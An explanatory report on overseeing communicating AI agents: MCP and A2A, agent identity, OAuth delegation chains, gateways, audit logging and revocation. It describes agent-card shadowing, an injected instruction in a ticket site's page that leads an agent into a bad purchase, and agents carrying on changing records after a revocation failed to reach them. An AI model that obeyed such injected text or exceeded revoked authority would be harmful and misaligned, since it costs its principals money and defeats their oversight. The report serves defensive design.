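# Supervising many communicating AI agents: identity, sessions, gateways and oversight problems

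## Agents, messages, sessions and gateways

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps. The model produces a plan, the program carries out an action with a tool, the result returns to the model as new text, and the loop repeats until the task ends. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as the test of whether something is an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They call a system "multi-agent" when more than one agent operates in it and the agents can affect what each other does or knows.

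Supervising a single agent mostly means reading one record of what it did. With several agents, the operator also has to work out which agent acted, for whom, as part of which job, and what the agents told each other.

### One trip, three agents

The A2A Project's *What is A2A?* gives the standard example, in which a user asks an assistant to plan an international trip and the task requires separate agents for flights, hotels, tours and currency. The flight and hotel agents are enough to show the parts of such a system.

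Suppose Ana asks her assistant to arrange a four-day trip to Lisbon for at most €900. Ana is the principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. If she travels for work, her employer is arguably a principal too, and their preferences may differ. The assistant is an orchestrator, which means it splits the job and gives the parts to sub-agents, in this case one for the flights and one for the hotel. The flight agent is another copy of the assistant's model with different instructions, while the hotel agent belongs to an outside booking company.

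Each running copy is an instance with its own context, the text the model currently has to work from. Reid and colleagues count every instance as a distinct agent, even when many of them share one design. This distinction matters when something goes wrong. If forty instances of the flight agent ran that afternoon, "the flight agent did it" doesn't identify which one was responsible.

The flight agent queries an airline search tool and sends the orchestrator a message that the cheapest flight costs €240 and lands at 23:40. The orchestrator forwards the arrival time to the hotel agent, which finds a room with late check-in at €110 a night. The total for the flight and three nights is €570. Ana approves, and the sub-agents pay.

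Those messages, searches and payments make up one session, a bounded series of messages and actions that share context and permissions. The boundary matters because permissions should end with the session. When Ana comes back in June to ask about Oslo, agents should no longer be able to use her permission to spend €900 on Lisbon.

The company behind the assistant may also send the agents' traffic through a gateway, a service between sender and recipient that can identify who sent each request, allow or refuse it, and log it. The gateway can't do any of this for traffic that takes another route.

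### What MCP and A2A do

Two open standards cover the two kinds of traffic in Ana's trip. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects them to other agents. Both are now part of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body hosted by the Linux Foundation. A2A joined on 17 August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

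MCP is the older of the two. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Its architecture has three roles: host, client and server. The host is the program that runs the agent, and it creates a separate client for each server it needs. Each server offers a tool or data source. The flight agent's host would therefore run one client for the airline search and another for Ana's calendar. According to the architecture page of the Model Context Protocol, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The calendar server, for example, receives only a question about dates. The host enforces this separation, so it holds only if the host works correctly.

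The biggest change in the current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, directly affects supervision. Previously, a client and a server opened with a handshake, and later requests could carry a session identifier. The new version removes both (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version, client name and list of capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. Developers wanted this change because it makes large deployments much easier to run.

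The result is mixed for a supervisor. Requests over the web must now state the method and the tool's name in their headers, the short labels in front of a message's body. A gateway can therefore let the flight agent use "search" and block it from using "pay" without opening the body. But the protocol no longer marks which requests belong together, so an application that needs continuity has to create its own handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back with each later call. The maintainers prefer this because the model can see the handle. However, whether anyone can regroup Ana's requests afterwards now depends on what each application's developers built. The client name doesn't help either, because the client supplies it.

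A2A handles the hotel side. Google launched it in April 2025, and version 1.0, the first stable one, froze on 12 March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, boils it down to four objects:

- An agent card is a small file, usually at a fixed web address, that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
- A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a current state.
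- A message carries text, files or structured data.
- An artifact is what the task produced, here the hotel booking.

A task moves through named states. It can be in progress, finished (completed, failed, cancelled or rejected), or on hold until the agent gets more input or an authorisation. The orchestrator sees little beyond these states. A2A is designed to treat the remote agent as opaque, so the orchestrator can't see the hotel agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The A2A Project presents this as a benefit because companies can cooperate without exposing their internals, but it also puts a hard limit on what a supervisor on Ana's side can find out. If the hotel agent consulted three other agents before answering, the protocol doesn't require the booking company to disclose it.

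Neither A2A nor MCP appears to have changed since. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list a connector dated 2 November 2026 that still uses A2A 1.0.0. Blycha, Myint and colleagues consulted the July revision of MCP on the same day for *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Computer security distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines what that party may do. A hotel guest who shows valid identification has been authenticated but is still not authorised to enter another guest's room. A2A's Go library, documented on pkg.go.dev, has one error message for requests without valid credentials and another for callers who lack permission for the operation.

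An access token is the usual way to avoid logging in again with every request. After checking Ana's identity, a server issues a string of characters, normally with an expiry date and a list of permitted actions, and her assistant attaches it to each request. Anyone who holds a token of the common "bearer" type can use it, so passing Ana's own token down a chain of sub-agents is a bad idea. Engineers therefore devised token exchange, which swaps her token for one with narrower permissions.

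A public-key signature instead shows that a document came from a particular source and that nobody has altered it. The signer uses a secret key to produce the signature, and anyone can use a mathematically linked public key to check that the signature matches both the document and that key. If someone changes even one character of the document, the check fails.

An orchestrator downloads an agent card from the network and sends work to whatever address the card contains. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare reports an attack that the security firm Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. Ana's dates and payment details would then go to the attacker. Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign a card. The signer first puts the card in a standard form, because the same content in a different order would otherwise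 produce a different signature. The recipient repeats this step before checking the signature.

But a valid signature shows only that the card is intact and that the holder of a certain key signed it. A dishonest organisation can sign a card too, so somebody still has to decide whether the organisation behind the key deserves Ana's business, and cryptography can't make that decision. Ghumare makes a similar point about tasks, arguing that possession of a task's identifier should not by itself give anyone access to the task.

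### Why communication changes supervision

If any agent may contact any other, *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Each agent has *n* − 1 possible partners, but *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, so we divide by 2. The three agents in Ana's trip make 3 pairs, ten agents make 45, and 1,200 agents, about the number in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, make 719,400.

That last figure counts the pairs that could communicate, and in most systems nearly all of them never will. It also leaves out group communication, such as a post on a shared board that can reach 1,199 readers at once. The formula does show that the supervisor's problem grows much faster than the number of agents. Going from 10 agents to 1,200 multiplies the agents by 120 and the possible pairs by nearly 16,000.

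The severity of this problem depends on how messages are routed. If they all go through one hub, 1,200 agents need only 1,200 connections, and a single log can hold all of the traffic. This arrangement is the easiest to supervise, but the hub is a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole system fails. A complete log may still go unread. Ten agents that each send one message a minute produce 600 messages an hour, but a person who spends ten seconds on each message can read only 360 in that time.

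When the flight agent and the hotel agent message each other directly, each agent's log holds only half of the exchange. The logs may belong to different companies, with different clocks and different rules about what to keep. The supervisor has to collect and match the two halves, and may have no right to see the booking company's half.

Shared files and services are a difficult case because they do not look like communication. Suppose the flight agent types "arrives 23:40" into a shared itinerary, and an hour later the hotel agent reads it and books late check-in. Information has passed between them, but neither sent the other a message. The log shows a write and, if the service records reads, a read. A calendar, a code repository or a database can serve the same purpose. MCP's rule that servers cannot see into each other does not prevent this, since both agents are legitimately using the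 same server. Reid and colleagues rightly count shared files as a link between agents, alongside structured calls and natural-language messages.

Agents may well meet by accident more often than by design. Reid and colleagues consulted people in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and agent start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations connected their agents on purpose, although coding tools that launch their own worker agents were an exception. Where agents did meet, it was often by accident, in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Yet the Linux Foundation says more than 150 organisations support A2A, and the Agentic AI Foundation reports that companies such as Huawei use it in production. Both accounts can be true, because supporting a protocol is much easier than running a business on it, and Reid and colleagues did not consult a representative sample of firms. Still,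 a supervisor who watches only the official agent-to-agent channel could miss most of the interactions between agents.

### Prevent, notice, stop, reconstruct

"Oversight" covers several jobs, and a tool that does one well can be useless for another. Suppose the hotel agent is about to pay €1,400 for a non-refundable suite.

To prevent the payment, the supervisor could have a gateway refuse any amount above Ana's €900 limit, provided the payment goes through the gateway and the gateway can identify whose limit applies. The new MCP headers are not enough, because they name the tool but the amount is in the request body. The rule also has to exist beforehand, so prevention works best against problems that somebody has foreseen.

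To notice the payment, the supervisor needs a signal that stands out from routine traffic, and someone or something to act on it. Stopping the payment requires a working control and enough time. A2A lets a client request cancellation of a running task, but the request returns an error if the task has already finished. Cancelling the task would not recover the €1,400 if the money had already left the account. Agents work so fast that there can be very little time to act after noticing a problem, which is why Reid and colleagues argue for relying more on automatic guardrails and less on escalation to a human.

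Reconstruction means working out afterwards which instance booked the suite, on what information and with whose permission. A complete log would let Ana's company explain the loss of the €1,400 in detail, but would not have prevented it. Reconstruction also depends on records that somebody decided to keep beforehand. One request may pass from an agent through a gateway to several MCP servers, and each layer keeps its own records. Ghumare advises developers to label their traces with A2A's task and context identifiers (a context groups related tasks) before they have many agents.

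### Collusion, cascading error and attribution

Collusion is coordination between agents that serves them or their goals against the interests of a principal or a third party. Two petrol stations on the same road collude against drivers when they quietly stop undercutting each other. For software, the word describes a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and Reid and colleagues state that it does not imply human-like intent.

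A cascading error is a mistake by one agent that others accept and build on. For example, someone posts the wrong wedding date in a family chat, and six people book trains for that day. Those six people acted reasonably, which is why such errors are hard to catch by checking each participant separately.

Attribution means establishing which agent caused an outcome, at which step and under whose authority. Sometimes there is no clear answer, because the harm came from a combination of actions that were each acceptable. Even a complete technical answer can leave legal responsibility unsettled. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They propose a legal registry for agents, so they have an interest in the gap being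 large, but the distinction holds without the registry. If the hotel agent buys the suite with a valid token, the log can show whose token it was, but contracts and courts determine whether Ana, her employer, the assistant's maker or the booking company owes the €1,400.

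## Passing identity and authority from a person to an agent and its sub-agents

A log can show which agent paid for Ana's hotel suite only if the agent logged in as itself. Many agents instead log in with the customer's password and one-time code, so the website records an ordinary human login. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), which covers a product meant to fix this, describes the practice as impersonation rather than delegation. When an order goes wrong, the logs point to the customer, and the business probably ends up paying for the dispute.

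Some large companies have shut agents out. Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse in September 2026, and JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from customer accounts a month later. But a website can only block the agents it recognises, and it may mistake an agent that logs in with Ana's password for Ana herself.

According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while another 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed secret string that works for anyone who has it, so ten agents sharing one key look like one agent in the log.

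The alternative is for the agent to log in as itself, with proof that a person sent it and a list of what it may do. Most of the parts already exist, because engineers built them for ordinary software. The work of adapting them for agents happens mainly in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It held several sessions on the subject at IETF 127, its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco.

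### What there is to identify

"The flight agent" can refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority delegated to it. The operator should be listed too, since it is often the only party that anyone can sue.

| Thing identified | In Ana's case | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, which many other agents share | A description of the model, or a hash of its weights |
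| Configured agent | The instructions and tools that make it a flight agent | An agent card |
| Running instance | One of the forty copies that ran that afternoon | A short-lived certificate |
| Operator | The company that runs the assistant | A web domain or a signing key |
| Person and authority | Ana, and what she allowed | A login, and an access token |

An airline trying to slow a flood of requests needs to know which instance or operator is sending them. A court needs to know who ran the agent and what Ana permitted. Proving one row doesn't prove another, and a lot of confusion in this field comes from products that prove one row and advertise it as "agent identity".

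### Identifying a running program

Engineers call a running program a workload. Cloud companies have had the problem of identifying workloads for years, since thousands of copies of a program may start and stop in an hour, and nobody wants to hand each of them a password. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is the usual answer. It works roughly like this:

1. The operator writes a rule in advance. For example, a process that starts from a certain software package on a certain cluster may have the identifier "travel/flight-agent".
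2. The new process asks a local service for its identity. It presents no password. The service checks with the operating system or the cluster what the process actually is.
3. If the facts match the rule, the service gives the process a certificate that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key and expires soon afterwards.
4. The process presents the certificate to other programs and uses the key to prove that the certificate belongs to it.

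The main advantage is that there is no permanent secret to leak. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), an IETF working group, is extending the idea to programs that work across several systems. At the IETF's previous meeting, according to its notes, the engineer Brian Campbell said that WIMSE is for traffic inside one organisation's zone of trust and OAuth, described below, is for traffic that leaves it.

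Campbell is also one of four engineers behind the IETF draft *AI-Auth* (2026), which treats an AI agent as just another workload and introduces no new protocol. According to API Evangelist, a site that reviews technical standards, the draft's position is that the industry is reinventing a mostly solved problem. The draft requires each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier. When its supporters presented it to the WIMSE group in June, they argued that AI is software and that nobody has to start from scratch (IETF minutes, 2026).

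This is mostly right, but "one identifier per agent" doesn't specify whether copies of an agent share an identifier. If the operator gives all forty copies of the flight agent the path "travel/flight-agent", the identifier names their shared design and can't be used to tell them apart. Giving each copy its own path makes them distinguishable in the log, but every rule that mentions the flight agent then has to cover forty names that may be gone within a minute. The OAuth group ran into the same issue on 1 June. The IETF's minutes (2026) record a question about whether the group could settle on WIMSE identities "and be done", and a note that an instance needs an identifier separate from that of its class.

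Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* covers a risk review by the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity. Some of the risks develop over time, including credentials that remain after the operator has retired the agent, and "identity drift", where an agent gains abilities while its level of trust stays the same. Certificates that expire within an hour remove most leftover credentials, but they don't prevent drift, because an operator can swap the model or rewrite the instructions and keep the same identifier.

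### Registration, and what happened at Moltbook

OAuth is the standard behind most "allow this app to see your calendar" screens. An authorisation server asks the user for permission and issues the app, called the client, an access token that the calendar service accepts. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, points out that OAuth is nearly two decades old. Its designers assumed that a developer would register each app with each server by hand.

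That stops working when any MCP client should be able to reach any MCP server. The existing workaround is dynamic client registration, in which the client sends a name, a logo and some addresses and immediately receives an identifier. Parecki (2026) points out in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* that the client needs no credentials to register, so a malicious program can use the name and logo of Ana's assistant and the server cannot detect this.

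His proposed fix is a Client ID Metadata Document. The developer publishes the client's details at a web address, which also serves as the client's identifier. The server fetches the details from that address, so the claim now depends on control of a domain. A new version of the draft, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), was published on 2 November. Parecki acknowledges that this approach doesn't solve the problem for desktop apps. Domains are also cheap, and their owners, like the signers of agent cards, may be dishonest.

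Moltbook, a message board for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what can happen when registering agents is easy. The board claimed about 1.5 million agents. In early February, the security company Wiz found the board's database open to outsiders and counted about 17,000 human owners behind those agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register agents repeatedly with a simple script, and the board did not check whether a poster was an AI or a person. The database also exposed about 1.5 million login tokens, which an outsider could have used to post as almost any agent on the board. Readers who saw many agents agreeing with each other could not tell how many owners were behind them.

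### Exchanging a token

Suppose the registration is sound and Ana has given her assistant a token. The assistant is about to hand part of the job to the flight agent. RFC 8693, which the IETF published in 2020, is the standard for this kind of token exchange.

The request to the authorisation server contains a subject token, which identifies the party whose authority will be used, and optionally an actor token, which identifies the party that will use it. Here the subject token is the one Ana's assistant holds, and the actor token is the flight agent's own credential, such as one based on its SPIFFE identity. The server verifies both tokens, checks the request against its own policy, and either issues a new token or refuses.

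If the new token names only Ana, the flight agent is impersonating her with the server's blessing. For delegation, the server adds a field named "act", short for actor. The "sub" field still names Ana, and "act" names the party acting for her. When authority passes through several hands, the server nests one "act" inside another:

```
"sub": "ana",
"act": { "sub": "flight-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "assistant" } }
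```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside it. This fragment therefore means that the flight agent is acting for Ana, and that the assistant held the authority before it. Another field, "may_act", can specify in advance who is allowed to act for her.

### A $200 flight token and a hotel

Ana's next trip is to Chicago, and she lets her assistant spend $500 on travel. The assistant gives the flight agent $200 for flights only. Their tokens would look something like this:

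| Field | Assistant's token | Flight agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf | Ana | Ana |
| Current actor | Assistant | Flight agent |
| Earlier actor | None | Assistant |
| Permitted purchases | Travel | Flights |
| Spending limit | $500 | $200 |
| Expiry | Tonight | In one hour |

Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels like "book-flights", which have no field for an amount. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds structured permissions, which can include an amount such as the $200.

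The flight agent then tries to book a $150 hotel room. The hotel service verifies the signature. The token hasn't expired, Ana is a real customer, and the price is below the $200 limit. But the service refuses the booking because only flights are permitted.

The flight agent could try to exchange its flight token for a hotel token at the authorisation server. Otsuka and colleagues say the defining constraint of delegation is that each step must narrow the permissions. RFC 8693 lets a server enforce that rule but doesn't require it, so whether the exchange fails depends on the server's policy. The legitimate way to get the room is to return to the assistant, which has authority for hotels.

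Agents can overspend a budget even when every token is correctly narrowed. If the assistant gives $200 each to a flight agent, a hotel agent and a tour agent, each token is narrower than Ana's, but together they allow $600 of spending. The flight agent could also exceed its own $200 limit by buying a $150 ticket from each of two airlines, since each airline would see only a purchase below the limit. A token is a signed note that doesn't keep a running total, so the authorisation server, the payment company or a gateway that all the purchases go through has to keep one.

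The example also assumes that the hotel service can distinguish a flight from a hotel room in a token that someone else issued, which is far from normal today. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports an assessment of government services by Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank. She rated the ability to identify the person who approves an action as strong, and the ability to establish whom an agent acts for as partial. The ability to confirm that a particular action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built".

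### What the chain of actors is for

Suppose the airline has no objection to the flight agent but distrusts Ana's assistant, which appears in the nested field, because of earlier fraud. Can the airline consider the whole chain and refuse to sell the ticket because of the assistant?

Under RFC 8693, a service must base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the service can't refuse a request because the assistant is one of them. Only the authorisation server can exclude the assistant, by refusing the exchange that would give the flight agent its token.

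So the nested chain mainly helps people reconstruct what happened and does little for prevention. Even for reconstruction, a reader has to trust the last authorisation server to have copied the history correctly, because that server signs the token as a whole and the earlier agents don't sign their own entries. The chain also stops at any step that doesn't use OAuth. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on an IETF proposal for auditing agents, noted that some steps will use API keys, cookies or home-made session tokens, and asked for guidance on how to link those steps. This looks like the usual case for now, given how many companies run agents on shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues regard the lack of a deployed standard for verifying multi-step chains as the central gap in accountability.

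The chain also doesn't determine whom an agent may contact. The flight agent's token lets it buy from airlines, but it would need a separate permission to message the tour agent, such as a contact token from a registry.

### Crossing from one company to another

If Ana travels for work, her assistant has to deal with a booking company that has its own authorisation server. Normally that server would show her a consent screen, and her employer would never find out that she had connected the two. The OAuth group's draft for an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, moves this decision to the employer. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.)

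1. Ana signs in through her employer's login provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant returns this statement to the login provider in a token exchange and requests a grant addressed to the booking company.
3. The provider consults the employer's policy. If the employer allows this assistant to use this booking company for Ana, the provider signs a short-lived grant, the ID-JAG.
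4. The assistant presents the grant to the booking company's authorisation server, which verifies it and issues its own access token.

Ana's assistant can't buy anything with the ID-JAG alone. The booking company still decides what the token it issues permits, and it must already trust the employer's login provider. The employer gains one place where it can see and cut off its agents' connections. But Ana is no longer asked to approve her assistant's connections, and the login provider learns about every outside service it connects to.

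None of this helps if someone steals a token. If the flight agent's token is a bearer token and ends up in a log file, a stranger who reads the file can use it to buy flights. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published as RFC 9449 in 2023, prevents this by tying the token to a key. The agent creates a pair of keys, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the agent sends a new statement covering the type of request, the address, the time and the token. It signs the statement with the private key, which a stranger with only the token doesn't have. The airline checks that the signature is valid and that the key matches the fingerprint.

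Companies are starting to tie sessions to agents' keys. Meta and Sierra published a draft Personal Agent Protocol in October 2026 that does this, and Descope's product uses DPoP for it, according to Help Net Security. But if forty instances share one key, a valid signature doesn't show which of them sent the request. A key also shows only that the same holder has returned. It doesn't show that a person granted the holder authority, because agents can make their own keys, as some of the OpenAI agents did in July 2026.

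### A harmful purchase with valid tokens

Suppose everything above works. The flight agent has its own identity, a token for up to $200 of flights and a matching key. It opens the website of a dubious ticket seller, which has hidden an instruction in the page telling AI agents to choose its non-refundable fare. The flight agent buys that fare for $195, for a flight in the wrong week.

Every check passes, because the agent is who it claims to be, Ana did authorise flights, and $195 is under the limit. Otsuka and colleagues point out more generally that a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Narrow permissions do limit the damage, since the same trick could have cost Ana $500 with the assistant's token.

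One remedy is to ask Ana to approve the purchase. Descope's product can hold a fare overnight and send her phone a request with the airline, the times and the total, which she can approve in the morning. She'd have a decent chance of spotting the wrong week. But Otsuka and colleagues object that such approvals can't keep up with autonomous agents. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads the identity programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns of "consent exhaustion" in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Both problems matter far more for an agent that makes hundreds of small requests than for one that buys a single plane ticket. Approval seems worth the trouble for purchases that are rare, expensive and hard to undo.

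### IETF 127 and NIST

The San Francisco meeting mostly dealt with defining the problem. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session there of the OAuth and WIMSE groups. Participants discussed what an OAuth client identifier refers to, since people have been vague about whether it means a piece of software or one running copy of it. This vagueness becomes a problem when an agent creates a sub-agent for part of a task, because the airline on the other end may need to know about the copy, the software, the parent agent, or none of these.

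*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a request for a separate IETF session on audit trails, proposes common formats for audit records and a way to pass audit context from one system to the next. Kühlewind filed the request in May, and the IETF declined it on 6 July. The accompanying draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims to rebuild the full chain from a user's intent to the final action, including delegations that change along the way.

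By November AUDIT had its session, a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF holds to find out whether there is enough interest and agreement to form a working group. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside time for the difference between logging and auditing, three use cases (end users, company cloud systems, and audio and text), and half an hour of open discussion about the scope. This was still a long way from a standard, and because IETF groups confirm their decisions on mailing lists, a session in San Francisco could at most show which way people were leaning.

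NIST is at a similar stage. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 and received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. In August it described problems it was already seeing, such as people sharing too many credentials with their agents, and it later published a summary of the feedback. It has since decided to cover consumers as well as companies. According to Biometric Update, Galluzzo said that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh, and that more favoured adapting them. NIST is now looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated what to them. A company deploying agents this year has standards for the individual steps, but no official guidance on combining them.

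### The privacy objection

Flanagan suggests that liability is perhaps the best reason to identify an agent. If Ana's agent exceeds her budget or buys something she ruled out, a record of who took part and what authority they had would help settle who pays.

But a record of what Ana's agents did also reveals things about Ana. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays below a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A list of visited airline websites would reveal far less than this request. No single company in the transaction needs all the details in the request, but anyone who can link the records gets them.

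Identifiers make it easy for services to link their records about a person. In the tokens for the Chicago trip, every service sees "ana". If the authorisation server replaces her name with a random number, the services can still match their records if they all receive the same number. Even when the token contains nothing about the person, the agent's own identifier can reveal who she is if she is its only user. *AI-Auth* calls for a stable identifier because authorisation, delegation and audit all depend on it, but a stable identifier would also help a data broker link a person's records.

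OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, already offers one answer to this by allowing a login provider to give each service a different identifier for the same person. The airline and the hotel would each have a different number for Ana, and only the provider could match them. Selective disclosure goes further by letting the holder of a signed credential reveal some fields and hide the rest. Flanagan suggests first asking what each service needs to know. Establishing that an agent is authorized to take an action doesn't necessarily require identifying the person who authorized it.

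These methods help keep the airline and the hotel from linking their records about Ana, but the login provider can still link them because it holds the list that connects the numbers. The methods also achieve little where a service needs her real name, as an airline does for the ticket. They would help most with searching and comparing before a purchase, when nobody needs to know who she is.

The two sides may be less opposed than they appear. Settling a dispute over $195 requires someone to be able to open the record afterwards, but every airline and hotel doesn't need to see the full chain during booking. Somebody would still have to keep the records and decide who can open them, and Ana's privacy would depend heavily on whether that was her employer, the assistant's maker or a neutral third party.

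## An open-source gateway between agents and their tools

A gateway could keep the running total of what Ana's agents spend. One open-source gateway is agentgateway, which the company Solo.io created and the Linux Foundation (2025) took over in August 2025. It moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in June 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists four kinds of traffic that agentgateway carries: MCP, A2A, requests to language models, and conventional API traffic (ordinary requests from one program to another). The foundation also reports more than 300 active contributors, by the project's own count.

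### The path of one request

Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant sends all its agents' traffic through agentgateway, and the flight agent searches for flights to Chicago. The airline has an ordinary web API and no MCP server. The request goes through roughly these steps, most of which follow an order that agentgateway's *Policy processing order* sets out:

1. **Arrival.** The gateway accepts the connection. It notes the sender's network address, the path and the start time.
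2. **Identity check.** It verifies a signed token, a password or an API key. The details of that credential then become available to later rules and to the log.
3. **Policy decision.** It can ask an outside authorisation service first, and then applies its own rules, such as one that lets the flight agent use "search" but not "pay". Rate limits come after that, so a caller without valid credentials can't use up anyone's quota. If the gateway refuses the request, the log keeps the status code.
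4. **Translation.** The gateway turns the MCP tool call into the kind of web request that the airline's API accepts. It can also translate between old and new versions of MCP, and Posta, Pathan and Kobler, in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, describe how it can handle the ID-JAG token exchange for agents that don't support it.
5. **Forwarding.** It connects to the airline and adds any credentials the airline requires. The log records the route and the destination.
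6. **Response.** The airline's answer comes back through the gateway. If the answer comes from a language model, filters can mask or reject parts of it, and the log can show which filter acted and why.
7. **Log entry.** The gateway writes one line for the whole request, including how long it took.

The gateway looks like an MCP server to the flight agent and like a client to a real MCP server, as Suez (2026) explains in *Agentgateway out the gate with support for the 2026-07-28 MCP specification*.

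According to agentgateway's *MCP observability*, the default log line includes the method, the target server, the tool's name, and identifiers for the session and the trace. The operator has to add the arguments and the result. Without them, the company can see that the flight agent searched for flights, but not which dates it searched or what the airline returned. The log line for a payment would not show the amount.

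Operators can also leave entire requests out of the log. agentgateway's *View and customize access logs* includes an example filter that keeps only requests that ended in an error. This saves storage and helps with debugging, but it's a poor choice for supervision because a harmful purchase that succeeds would not be logged.

Messages between agents take a similar route. In the test setup in agentgateway's *Connect to an agent*, the gateway fetches the other agent's card and replaces the address on it with its own, so later messages go to the gateway first. The log line for a test message in October 2026 includes the method, the task's final state and the context identifier, but not the message text. A shadowing attacker changes the card in the same way, but here the company has chosen who makes the change. Changing the address would presumably also invalidate a signed card unless the gateway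 signed the new version.

### What one gateway can do that separate agents can't

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues against the alternative, in which the company tells every agent what it may do and relies on each one to comply. It compares this to company networks, where engineers once had to keep many separate firewalls and access lists consistent. Later designs put the decisions in one central server and left the network switches to enforce them. The paper would leave a control to the endpoint only if the endpoint can do the whole job correctly. An agent may ignore its own guardrail, for example after a web page has tricked it, which is a good argument for putting the control outside the agent.

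A gateway also lets the company change a rule once for all forty copies of the flight agent. Rules can depend on the current task (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). A research agent might be allowed to search the web but not to send email unless somebody has approved communication for that task.

The third benefit is a shared trace identifier, a random string that marks all the requests from one job. Roitman recommends that the gateway assign one when Ana's request enters the system and pass it along with every later call. Trace identifiers matter more now that MCP has dropped its session identifier. If something goes wrong, the company can look up one string in the log and find the flight search, the hotel search and the payments together.

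The gateway can't maintain the trace alone, though. When the flight agent receives a task and then queries the airline, the gateway receives two separate requests. The flight agent's software has to copy the trace identifier from the first request into the second, or the trace breaks there. Retries cause a similar problem because an agent often changes its request before trying again. A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on clusters of machines, would give all the attempts the same trace identifier.

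Finally, a gateway gives administrators a single place to revoke access. If the flight agent starts misbehaving, an administrator can block it at the gateway without contacting every airline. But a large gateway usually runs as several copies, and the block has to reach all of them. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. Two policy engines, one in front of a file store and one in front of a database, received 225 calls between them after a revocation. When both engines had the new rule, they refused all 225. When the file engine still had the old rule, it allowed all 112 of its calls, while the database engine refused its 113.

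The paper then repeated the test with agents that could react to the results, with 20 runs for each condition. When the revocation worked, the agents made 31 further calls, and the engines refused all of them. When the revocation didn't arrive, the agents made 344 further calls and changed files or database records 145 times. They probably made more calls in the second case because agents tend to give up after a refusal and carry on after a success. These tests don't measure how often revocations go missing in real companies, but they show that an administrator should wait for confirmation from every copy of the gateway before treating an agent as blocked.

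### A loop that a limit stops

Agents that call other agents can get stuck in a loop. Suppose the flight agent won't choose a flight until it knows the hotel's check-in time, and the hotel agent won't choose a room until it knows the arrival time. Each asks the other. Roitman suggests that the gateway count how deep a chain of calls has become and refuse to go beyond a limit, such as five:

| Depth | Call | Gateway's decision |
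|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant asks flight agent | Forward |
| 2 | Flight agent asks hotel agent | Forward |
| 3 | Hotel agent asks flight agent | Forward |
| 4 | Flight agent asks hotel agent | Forward |
| 5 | Hotel agent asks flight agent | Forward |
| 6 | Flight agent asks hotel agent | Refuse and return an error |

The error goes back up the chain, and the assistant can then pick a flight itself or ask Ana.

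A depth limit works less well when agents make several calls at once. If every call leads to three more, perhaps because each agent checks three possible dates, a gateway with a limit of 5 forwards 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 calls before it refuses any. More generally, with *b* further calls per call and a limit of *d*, the total is (*b*^*d* − 1)/(*b* − 1). A budget is therefore useful as well. If each call costs 2 cents in model fees and the job has a budget of $1, the gateway stops the job after 50 calls, however the calls branch.

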